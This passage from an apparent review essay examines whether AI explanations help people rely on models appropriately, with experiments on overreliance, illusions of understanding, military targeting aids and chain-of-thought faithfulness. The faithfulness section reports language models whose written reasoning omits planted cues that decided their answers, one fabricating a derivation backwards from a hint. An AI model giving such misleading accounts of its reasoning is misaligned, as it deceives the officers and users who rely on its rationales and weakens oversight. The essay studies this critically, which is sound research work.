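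Later work has supported the finding that explanations rarely improve decisions. A meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues (2022), cited by Marusich and colleagues, found that explanations built from rules or lists of factors often improve decisions no more than the prediction alone. It is less clear whether explanations increase reliance. GPT-4o's neutral prose increased it, but the speed-dating explanations did not. The two experiments differ in so many ways that prose may not be the reason for the different results.

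### Confidence in wrong answers

Researchers can test how people respond to bad advice more directly by making the machine wrong on purpose. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School preprint, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

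In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a GPT-4o chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short rationale. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% when the chatbot was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People with access rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people who worked alone, though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

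The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and people without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many would have given the same wrong answer anyway. The fall from 46% to 32% is better evidence of harm, and it is large, especially since it includes the puzzles on which people never opened the chat. The experiment cannot show whether the rationales contributed, because every answer came with one.

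Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that explanations can affect people's confidence in a model's answers. Participants read a question and a language model's explanation of its answer, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions.

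Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, so the models had useful information that was missing from their explanations.

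The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. Long ones made people more confident than short ones, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am not sure the answer is [B]", helped them do that just as well. When the researchers looked only at cases where the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, so the exact figures are out of date, but an accurate statement of uncertainty helped people more than another hundred words of explanation. This agrees with an earlier experiment that Marusich and colleagues cite, in which people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain the machine was.

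### When checking is worth the effort

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, incentives and feedback made people more selective about which of a chatbot's answers they followed. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, though they still followed more than half. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had not simply become suspicious of it.

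The experiment combined the payment with the feedback, so it cannot separate their effects. The speed-dating study suggests that feedback alone may not do much. The results may differ partly because people can check the price of the ball with a little arithmetic but have no such way to tell from a table of ratings whether two strangers will want to meet again.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking a machine's answer against what they stand to gain. If reading the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, people skip the explanation and accept the answer.

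In a set of maze experiments, a simulated AI suggested which exit was the right one, and some participants also saw its proposed path highlighted. The highlighting made little difference in easy mazes, where people could find the way themselves. It reduced overreliance in hard mazes, which take a long time to solve, because checking whether a highlighted line runs through a wall takes only a few seconds. The benefit shrank when the explanations were made harder to use. Higher pay also reduced overreliance. These results suggest that explanations can help, provided they make a wrong answer much easier to detect.

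GPT-4o's narratives about students don't meet this condition. A reader can confirm that a student has missed only two classes, but that doesn't show whether the student will pass. The line "classified on vehicle movements" has the same problem. If it linked to the footage and gave its date, Weir could check in a minute whether the lorries existed and how recent the evidence was, but she would still need the trade register to find out whether they belonged to a bakery.

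Another approach is to make people think before they see or accept the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI. Some had to commit to a choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together these measures reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, although people still followed some bad advice. Participants least liked the designs that helped them most. The measures mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Shaw and Nave later found that people with more of this trait did better when the chatbot was wrong. If an army added such a step, it would therefore probably help some officers much more than others, and the army would have to resist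 complaints.

Knowledge of the subject seems to matter too. Ahn and colleagues cite work by Wang and Yin, who tested four explanation formats. Two slightly improved the match between trust and accuracy among people who knew more about the subject, but none did among people who knew little. We would expect this from Boyd's example of the boxer, who could learn from a single sentence because she already knew how to box.

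### Testing whether people understand the model

Most of these experiments record what people decided, and a few also tested what people had understood. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to turn SHAP values into short stories. SHAP is a common method that divides a model's score among the features that contributed to it, and its output is usually shown as a chart. The researchers asked 68 people questions about a credit-scoring model, giving half of them stories and half charts. The results show the share of people who answered correctly or, for the loan decision, agreed with the model.

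| Task | With a story | With a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 84% | 34% |
| Say how changes in two features would affect the decision | 65% | 49% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 68% | 62% |
| Decide whether to grant the loan | 44% | 44% |

The biggest gain is the least informative because the researchers had told GPT-4 to end each story with a summary, so people could pick the right sentence mainly by reading to the end. The what-if question comes closer to testing the kind of understanding that matters to Weir. The 16-point gain there is encouraging, though about a third of the people still got it wrong. The difference on the third question could be chance. Nobody answered without an explanation, so the experiment shows that stories work better than charts that most people find hard to read, but not how much stories help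 compared with no explanation.

Better understanding did not make people agree with the model more often. That isn't a failure, because someone can understand exactly why a model rejected an applicant and still disagree, like the loan officer who knew about the gap in the training data. But the loan question had no correct answer, so the survey cannot show whether people who understood more also made better decisions.

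A story can also convince people without being accurate. In another of these surveys, lay readers found the stories convincing in 93% of cases. Yet in the paper's sample story about a loan, GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lived in his own house, although the data listed him as renting. Researchers test separately, on the models themselves, whether explanations match what actually drove an output.

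In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations*, Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne (2023) compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones, such as "because you asked for a high amount, your application was not approved". Their four experiments covered a familiar subject, drinking and driving, and an unfamiliar one, chemical safety.

People considered the counterfactual explanations more helpful than the causal ones. They were no better at predicting the AI's decisions with them, but they did make more accurate decisions of their own. These results only partly support the idea that people understand a system once they hear what would have changed its output. Perhaps an explanation of one case doesn't give them enough information about the next, just as the display gave Weir information about the traffic and the radio emissions but not about the label.

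People did better with the familiar subject than with the unfamiliar one when the AI's decisions were right, but worse when they were wrong. An army therefore shouldn't assume that an officer's experience will protect her from a bad explanation.

### Feeling that one understands

People tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices work, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because they had discovered gaps they hadn't known about. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for the plots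 of films. People usually notice when they can't name a capital, but they can easily mistake knowing what a zip does for knowing how it works.

Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who read machine explanations. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), people without technical training studied SHAP explanations of individual decisions and tried to work out how the model behaved in general. They felt they understood it, but rated their understanding lower after the researchers tested them.

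This is consistent with Zagzebski's claim that nobody can understand something without understanding that they do, since she could say that these people never understood. But it does mean that feeling you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do. An officer who reads twenty explanations in a shift may feel that she knows the system, when she has only seen which inputs mattered in twenty cases. If her commander wants to find out whether she understands it, he should ask her to predict the output for a new compound, not whether she feels confident.

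### When people credit others with understanding

People also have to judge how well others understand in order to decide whom to consult. *Depth and deference* (Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, 2015) reports four experiments on when people will say that someone understands why something is so, and not merely that they know why.

In the first, participants read about Richard, who has learned that general relativity explains some oddities in Mercury's orbit but cannot answer any further question about it. On a seven-point scale, they rated him higher for "knowing why" the oddities occur than for "understanding why". When he had never connected the theory to the oddities, they gave him low ratings for both. Richard is much like the boy who heard about the faulty wiring, so Pritchard's reading of that case matches how many ordinary people talk. The ratings for knowing and understanding differed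 only in degree, though, which leaves some room for Hazlett's doubts.

The second experiment followed Edward, a student who learns about the extinction of the dinosaurs in stages. At first he can't explain it. Then he learns that an asteroid was responsible, then that debris from the impact blocked the sunlight that plants needed, and finally why other impacts had no such effect. Ratings of his knowledge and his understanding both rose as he learned more, but once he learned about the asteroid, his understanding was rated lower than his knowledge.

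The last two experiments tested what people use the word "understands" for. Participants read about eight characters who accidentally made an X appear on a computer screen. Some knew only which keys they had pressed, while one knew more about the hardware and software than anyone else. Participants rated each character's knowledge and understanding, and said whether the character would be a good person to ask for help.

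When the question was how to make an X appear, the two ratings predicted the answers equally well, with correlations of about 0.86. When it was whether to consult the character about some other computer problem, understanding was the better predictor, at 0.74 compared with 0.68. The fourth experiment gave a similar result, and participants also expected characters with more understanding to be better at solving such problems themselves. Wilkenfeld and colleagues conclude that we credit people with understanding partly to identify experts we should defer to. The correlations fit this conclusion but do not prove it. The researchers also excluded almost as many people as they kept, mostly under rules that covered wrong answers to comprehension questions.

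Nobody in these experiments judged a machine, so applying the results to software takes a further inference. With people, inferring expertise from a deep explanation is usually sound. Someone who can tell you about the debris, the sunlight and the plants can probably tell you something about volcanoes. A language model can write the same account of the dinosaurs, and a user who takes it as a sign of expertise may defer to the model on questions it answers badly. Lack and colleagues worried about this effect. The experiments on Richard and Edward suggest a way it could happen, but they don't show how often it does.

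### Why following less is not proof of understanding

A fall in overreliance doesn't necessarily mean that people have understood the machine. In the maze experiment, someone who rejects an exit because the highlighted path runs through a wall has understood the maze, but she may have no idea why the machine chose that path or when it will make the same mistake again. This hardly matters for a maze, where she can check every answer. It matters more for an officer, who can't inspect the inside of every compound.

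People can also follow a machine less for reasons unrelated to the case. In the army laboratory's experiment, people seemed to rely on the machine less with the propaganda narratives than with the neutral ones, perhaps because they found the tone unconvincing. In the speed-dating experiment, people who had been let down by the AI sometimes moved away from its next estimate, which might well have been right.

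Someone who follows wrong advice may still have thought about the problem. When a person consulted the chatbot and adopted its wrong answer, Shaw and Nave counted this as "cognitive surrender", meaning that the person accepted the answer without critical evaluation. On this measure, 73% of the consultations that produced a wrong answer ended in surrender. But some of these people may have worked through the puzzle and made the same mistake as the chatbot, and their choices would look the same as those of people who copied the answer.

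The standard design also leaves out many of the uses of understanding. Participants see a fixed set of facts, usually the same ones the machine used, and cannot look anything up. Weir improved on the system's recommendations because she knew what they were based on and checked whether it was true. A participant who realised that a prediction depended on an old record could not have found out how old it was. When explanations fail to improve accuracy in such an experiment, it may be because participants did not understand, or because they understood but could not act on it.

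An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by letting each participant recheck one input before deciding. In Weir's three-input case, a person who understood the recommendation would recheck the seven-year-old label rather than the traffic or the radio emissions.

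## Tests of language models: whether stated reasons are the ones that mattered

A person could choose to recheck the seven-year-old label only if the explanation mentioned it. Suppose a language model recommends classing the compound as a store and would not have done so without the label, but its written rationale describes only the lorries and the radio emissions. It would mislead Captain Weir even if every sentence in it about the compound were true.

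*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced the computation found that the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and 60. When they asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. That is a good explanation of how to add, but it leaves out much of what the model did.

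In another case, the researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value that would produce that answer.

Barez and colleagues count an explanation as faithful only if the answer depends on the stated steps and nothing critical is missing. They don't expect it to describe every computation, and they cite Fleisher's point that an idealized model can be enough. They would also like the reasoning to be sound, but grant that a language model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

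### Planting a cue

Researchers usually don't know which factors produced a model's answer, so they add one whose effect they can measure. The main test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to the option the cue points to.
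4. Check whether the model's reasoning mentions the cue.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the prompt contained worked examples whose right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the answer in that position for a new question. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the models wrote detailed justifications of wrong answers without ever mentioning the pattern.

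Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write at length before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is complete.

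Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose developers have released them for anyone to run. Cues changed 10,276 answers, and another model, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and bigger models did not reliably do better. It also varied with what the cue claimed:

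| Cue | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The low figure for the professor matters to an army. If a planner asks a model to assess "the suspected depot", the wording may act as a similar cue, and the rationale may not mention its effect.

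These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. A second way of scoring the same texts raised Young's overall average to 82.6%, and one model's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. So none of these figures can be taken as the rate at which models explain themselves faithfully. Both studies still show that a factor can decide an answer and be missing from the reasoning, and that this is not rare.

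The final answer a user sees is often less complete than the model's reasoning. Young searched for words connected with the cue and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap among 10,506 answers that a cue had changed. Only the reasoning mentioned the cue in 55.4% of these cases, and neither the reasoning nor the final answer did in 11.8%. An officer who reads only the final answer would therefore miss most of these influences, and would still miss some with access to the reasoning. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that it was less useful to an observer trying to tell what the model is doing.

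### What a missing cue proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the cue test treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful, when any short account of a huge computation has to leave things out. They ran the test on three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations failed. But when they replaced those explanations with three dots, a substantial share of the answers changed, up to 60% in one setting. The explanations had therefore helped to produce those answers, even though they never mentioned the cue.

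Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. When the cue was the professor, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning him at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When a data tag or a visual mark pointed to the answer, extra attempts made little difference. They conclude that leaving out the cue does not by itself prove that an explanation is unfaithful.

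This is a fair defence of the models, but it doesn't help Weir much. She reads one rationale, not sixteen, and if that one leaves out the label, it misleads her whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete.

A cue test also can't show whether the reasons a model does state affected its answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes an experiment that changed a small model's internal state at each stated step and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. It did for 76.9% of the steps. The usual method, which edits only the written text, gave 88.2%, which made the reasoning look more faithful than it was. A smaller model scored 54.8% on the stricter test and did worse as problems required more steps.

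*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work finding that a model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. At other times, a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. If this holds in military use, the written steps of a fuel calculation probably deserve more trust than a paragraph about why a building looks like a depot, because the model may have classified the building before it started writing.

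### Predicting the answer to a changed case

Weir wants to know what the model would have recommended if the lorries had not come. Researchers can test whether an explanation helps answer such a question by asking a reader to predict the model's answer to a changed case, first without the explanation and then with it. They call this counterfactual simulatability. It resembles the fourth ability Hills lists, drawing the right conclusion about a similar case.

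Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used the test to defend models' explanations. They asked 18 models to make predictions about people, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain each one. They then changed one or two facts, for example the patient's age, and had five other models predict the new answer. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

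gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 80% with one, they have gained 10 of a possible 30 points, or a third. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, producing between 11% and 37% of the possible gain. Accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points.

The explanations evidently contained information about how the models decide, but an outsider could have supplied most of it. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, readers did nearly as well. For the GPT-5 family the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for the other families it fell by less. The remaining difference suggests that models have some self-knowledge, but not much that shows up in their explanations.

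Mayne and colleagues call between 5% and 15% of the explanations highly misleading, meaning that all five readers predicted the wrong answer after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men, so the principle, though a respectable reason, had not decided the case. Explanations helped readers least on moral dilemmas like this, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% on predicting diabetes. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

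The readers in that study were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people, who saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to a related one. After they read GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could easily be chance. The model readers' accuracy rose far more, by about 15 percentage points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker. Their predictions matched the people's only about 60% of the time, so good results with model readers don't show that an officer would benefit equally.

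The participants' notes help explain why the gain was small. People did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also settled the new question. When the explanation focused on something else, they had no rule to apply, and sometimes a persuasive detail led them away from a correct guess.

The form of an explanation also affects how well it helps readers predict a model's answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a later paper, used language models as readers and had them predict how three small models would answer another question about the same passage. Seeing a small model's step-by-step reasoning raised the readers' accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while a justification written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. A plain statement of which sentence had most influenced the answer added 10 to 17 points, and a fluent paraphrase of the influential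 evidence added about 2. The earlier study found no such advantage for step-by-step reasoning, so this may depend on the task. But polished wording added little, and an army might do better to show officers the evidence that most influenced a recommendation.

### Asking the model what would change its answer

An officer could skip the prediction and ask the model what would have reversed its recommendation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven models answer this question. In one task, a model judged from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The task had only 1,920 possible combinations, so the researchers could run them all and see exactly where the model's answer changed.

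When simply asked for a change that would reverse the answer, the models suggested one that worked 97% of the time in this task. But the changes were usually far bigger than necessary. Across this task and two others, the models found the smallest effective change in only about 3% of cases. When OpenAI's o3 was asked what would make it value a house at more than $1.5 million, it often described the largest house the data allowed, with four floors and 10,000 square feet. That answer is correct, but a seller couldn't learn from it whether one more bathroom would be enough.

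When the researchers asked instead for the smallest change that would reverse the answer, most suggestions failed. In the income task, only 36% worked. The suggested changes were usually too small. For one model, the researchers reworded the question 50 ways to check whether unstable answers explained the failures, but 91% of the failed suggestions still failed under every rewording. Telling a model to predict its own behaviour step by step barely helped.

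Suggestions that fail are more dangerous for an officer than suggestions that go too far, because they can lead her to check an input, such as the night traffic, that could not have reversed the recommendation on its own.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A prompt can also improve an answer's appearance more than its accuracy. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models prompted to identify the important evidence first made smaller, more human-looking changes, but these were less faithful to the models' behaviour.

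Training models to predict their own behavior is more promising. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on thousands of experiments to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their response. The models improved even on types of cases that were not in their training. The study also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped an observer predict the effect of an edit better than the transcript alone did.

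Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model can run the changed case. In one of their examples, 26 of a model's 30 responses misstated which numbers a short program would return. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the program were misleading the model. When they changed the names to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. A full investigation of this kind, with 5 to 15 edits, cost one or two dollars. The result is evidence about what the model does that doesn't rely on the model's account of itself.

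### Checking an argument and trusting a report

A written rationale often mixes claims about the situation with claims about the model. Weir can check the footage to see whether lorries came to the compound on eleven nights out of fourteen, but the footage can't confirm that the model made its recommendation because of the lorries. Tests of faithfulness concern only claims about the model.

An unfaithful explanation can still contain a useful argument. Barez and colleagues describe a model calculating the perimeter of a right-angled triangle. It first gives the longest side as 16 cm, then uses the correct length of 13 cm without correcting the mistake, and ends with the right perimeter. The written steps can't be how the model reached its answer, but a reader can find the error, redo the calculation and accept the answer without knowing anything about the model. An unfaithful explanation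 also doesn't mean that the answer is wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct.

A target classification is harder to check than a triangle. Suppose the model's rationale is that the compound is probably a store because lorries come at night and the trade register lists no food business. Weir can confirm both facts and decide how strongly they support the conclusion. If she finds them sufficient, she has judged the matter herself, and it matters less whether the model reached its recommendation in the same way. But the model wrote the rationale to support a recommendation, so the rationale may omit evidence against the conclusion. She still has to ask what else could explain the lorries and what evidence the system had that the rationale doesn't mention.

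She also has to give the argument no more weight than it deserves. If the rationale mentions only the traffic and the radio emissions, she might find it a little weak but approve anyway, reasoning that the system agrees and is usually right. To that extent she would be deferring to the system, and the old label would have determined the outcome even though she never saw it.

Other rationales give Weir nothing to check. "The overall pattern of activity is consistent with military logistics" does not identify a lorry, date or sensor, so she can only take it on trust, as Captain Dorn must. An army should therefore require every rationale to link each factual claim to its source and date, and to list any inputs that the system received but the rationale does not mention. Weir would then see the label and its age even if the model had left them out of its argument.

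Testing the recommendation by changing an input requires rerunning the system that produced it, several times if its answers vary. If a classifier makes the recommendation and a language model only writes it up, even a perfectly faithful account of the language model's reasoning would not explain why the classifier chose this compound.

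## Studies with military personnel and simulated military tasks

An accurate explanation of a recommendation helps an operator only if she can use it while busy with other things. Researchers working for the US Army studied this long before language models became common, using displays that showed what a planning system recommended, why, and what outcome it projected. Most later military research has measured how much people trust a machine or follow its advice, and has seldom tested what they understand about it.

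### Plans, reasons and projected outcomes

In 2014, Chen and colleagues proposed that a system's display should show its current plan, the reasons for the plan, and the projected outcome with its uncertainty. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews three research programmes that tested displays of this kind.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports the best-known experiment, in which college students directed a group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the system offered a first-choice plan and an alternative. Participants carried out eight missions with the plans alone, eight with reasons added, and eight with projected outcomes and uncertainty added as well. In three of every eight missions, the first choice was wrong because the system had not taken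 something into account, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

Someone who always accepted the first choice would have been right five times in eight. People made better decisions as the display showed more, and with the fullest display they were best at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Their workload and response times did not increase. By contrast, explanations made people follow wrong predictions more often in the online experiments by Marusich and colleagues. The results may differ because Mercado's students had information that the system lacked. If they could see that a plan ignored the commander's intent, they had a reason to reject it, much as Captain Weir could use the trade register.

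Trust also rose with each level, although the system was wrong equally often at all three. People became better at telling good plans from bad ones, so the rise in trust is less worrying than if they had simply accepted more plans.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment and showed uncertainty separately from the other projections. People again did best with the fullest display, and their workload didn't increase, but this time they took longer to decide. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which reports two studies of such displays, found that trust did not increase further when uncertainty was added. An operator who learns that a plan is uncertain has no reason to trust it more, so this isn't a drawback if people make better decisions.

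Selkowitz and colleagues did test whether people understood a robot's reasoning and could predict what would happen to it next. Participants watched for threats in a simulated infantry mission while keeping track of a robotic mule that carried supplies. They answered both kinds of question better when the display included projected outcomes, such as the robot's arrival time, than when it showed only the plan and reasons. The differences were modest, with the display accounting for roughly 6% of the variation in scores. The fuller display already contained the robot's own projections, which makes the improvement in prediction less impressive. The improvement in comprehension is more interesting, because it suggests that people understand a reason better when they can see what follows from it.

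Wright and colleagues found that more information can also do harm. Their participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks, and a system called RoboLeader suggested route changes. Some people saw only the suggestion, some also saw a reason such as "Dense fog ahead", and others saw the reason with the age of the information, "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". In the first experiment, people knew little about the alternative route. The reason alone made them less complacent and improved their choices, but adding the age cancelled the benefit. People reported more trust in the two conditions in which they did worse.

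This complicates the advice that Weir's display should show the age of the database label. The 2018 review suggests that people found the age ambiguous. After an hour, the fog might have cleared or thickened, and participants could not tell which was more likely. Weir can interpret the date because she knows that a depot can change hands in seven years. An army that adds dates to its displays should also teach operators how quickly each kind of information becomes unreliable.

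In a second experiment, where people had information about both routes, the reasons harmed people who described themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

Chen's model later grew to include communication from the operator to the system. For example, if a plan depends on three constraints and an intelligence report shows that one no longer matters, the operator should be able to tell the system to ignore that constraint. A related planning system for trained military personnel already let operators revise constraints and ask for the rationale behind a plan. A briefing hosted by the National Academies lists further studies up to 2021, including some in helicopter cockpits and some by Australian defence scientists.

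We can learn little from these experiments about whether a language model's reasons would help as much, because Mercado and Stowers used a simulated planner and could make sure the reasons on the screen matched its plans.

### Advice about whose aircraft it is

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied reliance on a much larger scale in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

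In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The survey described the analyst or algorithm as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little background in AI to follow its advice most readily, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise its limits. They measured participants' familiarity with AI, knowledge of it, and experience of using it or programming. The table shows the estimated chance that participants switched their answer after receiving AI advice.

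| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the shape the researchers predicted, which they interpret as a shift from aversion to overreliance and then to roughly appropriate reliance. But it counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so someone who switches 16% of the time may be rejecting only bad advice or ignoring most advice regardless of quality. The curve is also uncertain at the upper end of the knowledge scale, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The results therefore show that people's background affects how readily they follow a machine, but not that experts are better at telling when it is wrong.

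*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets did the same task in 2025. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians.

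The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is hard to accept as a measure of aversion. They say they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the person, yet their 516 trials are close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). About half of that advice was correct, so the 229 reported rejections would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count more likely includes cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed. The researchers also caution that people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust of the machine.

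The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is more convincing, although its cause is unclear. Their training in AI and military decisions could explain it, but so could their greater skill at the task. Before receiving any advice, they got 77% of practice answers correct, compared with 52% for the civilians. The difference in following wrong advice remained after a statistical adjustment for this skill gap, but the groups also differed in nationality and in when they took the survey. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

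Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source was described as well tested, and whether the source was a person or an AI made little difference. This is sensible, but the quality of the testing is the kind of reason Captain Dorn has. The cadets also had Weir's kind of reason, because they could look at the wings. But nobody told them why the algorithm recommended an answer, so the experiment could not test whether they understood its recommendations.

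### Decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) report less reassuring results in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In a simulation, civilian participants identified people as enemy combatants or civilians and decided whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its disagreement was no evidence that a participant was wrong. Participants nevertheless reversed both their identifications and their decisions to kill.

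Under the override formula, someone who is right 70% of the time and randomly reverses half of the disputed answers will be right on only 50% of all disputed answers.

Holbrook and colleagues also varied how the robot looked. Whether it was physically present or on a screen made no difference. People trusted the most humanlike virtual robot modestly more than the least humanlike one, although the extra trust was not warranted.

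*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a close replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced this aversion and, according to the researchers, led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

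More thoughtful evaluation of machine recommendations would be a benefit, but less aversion to them is an improvement only if officers accept more of the sound ones without also approving more strikes on civilian sites such as bakeries.

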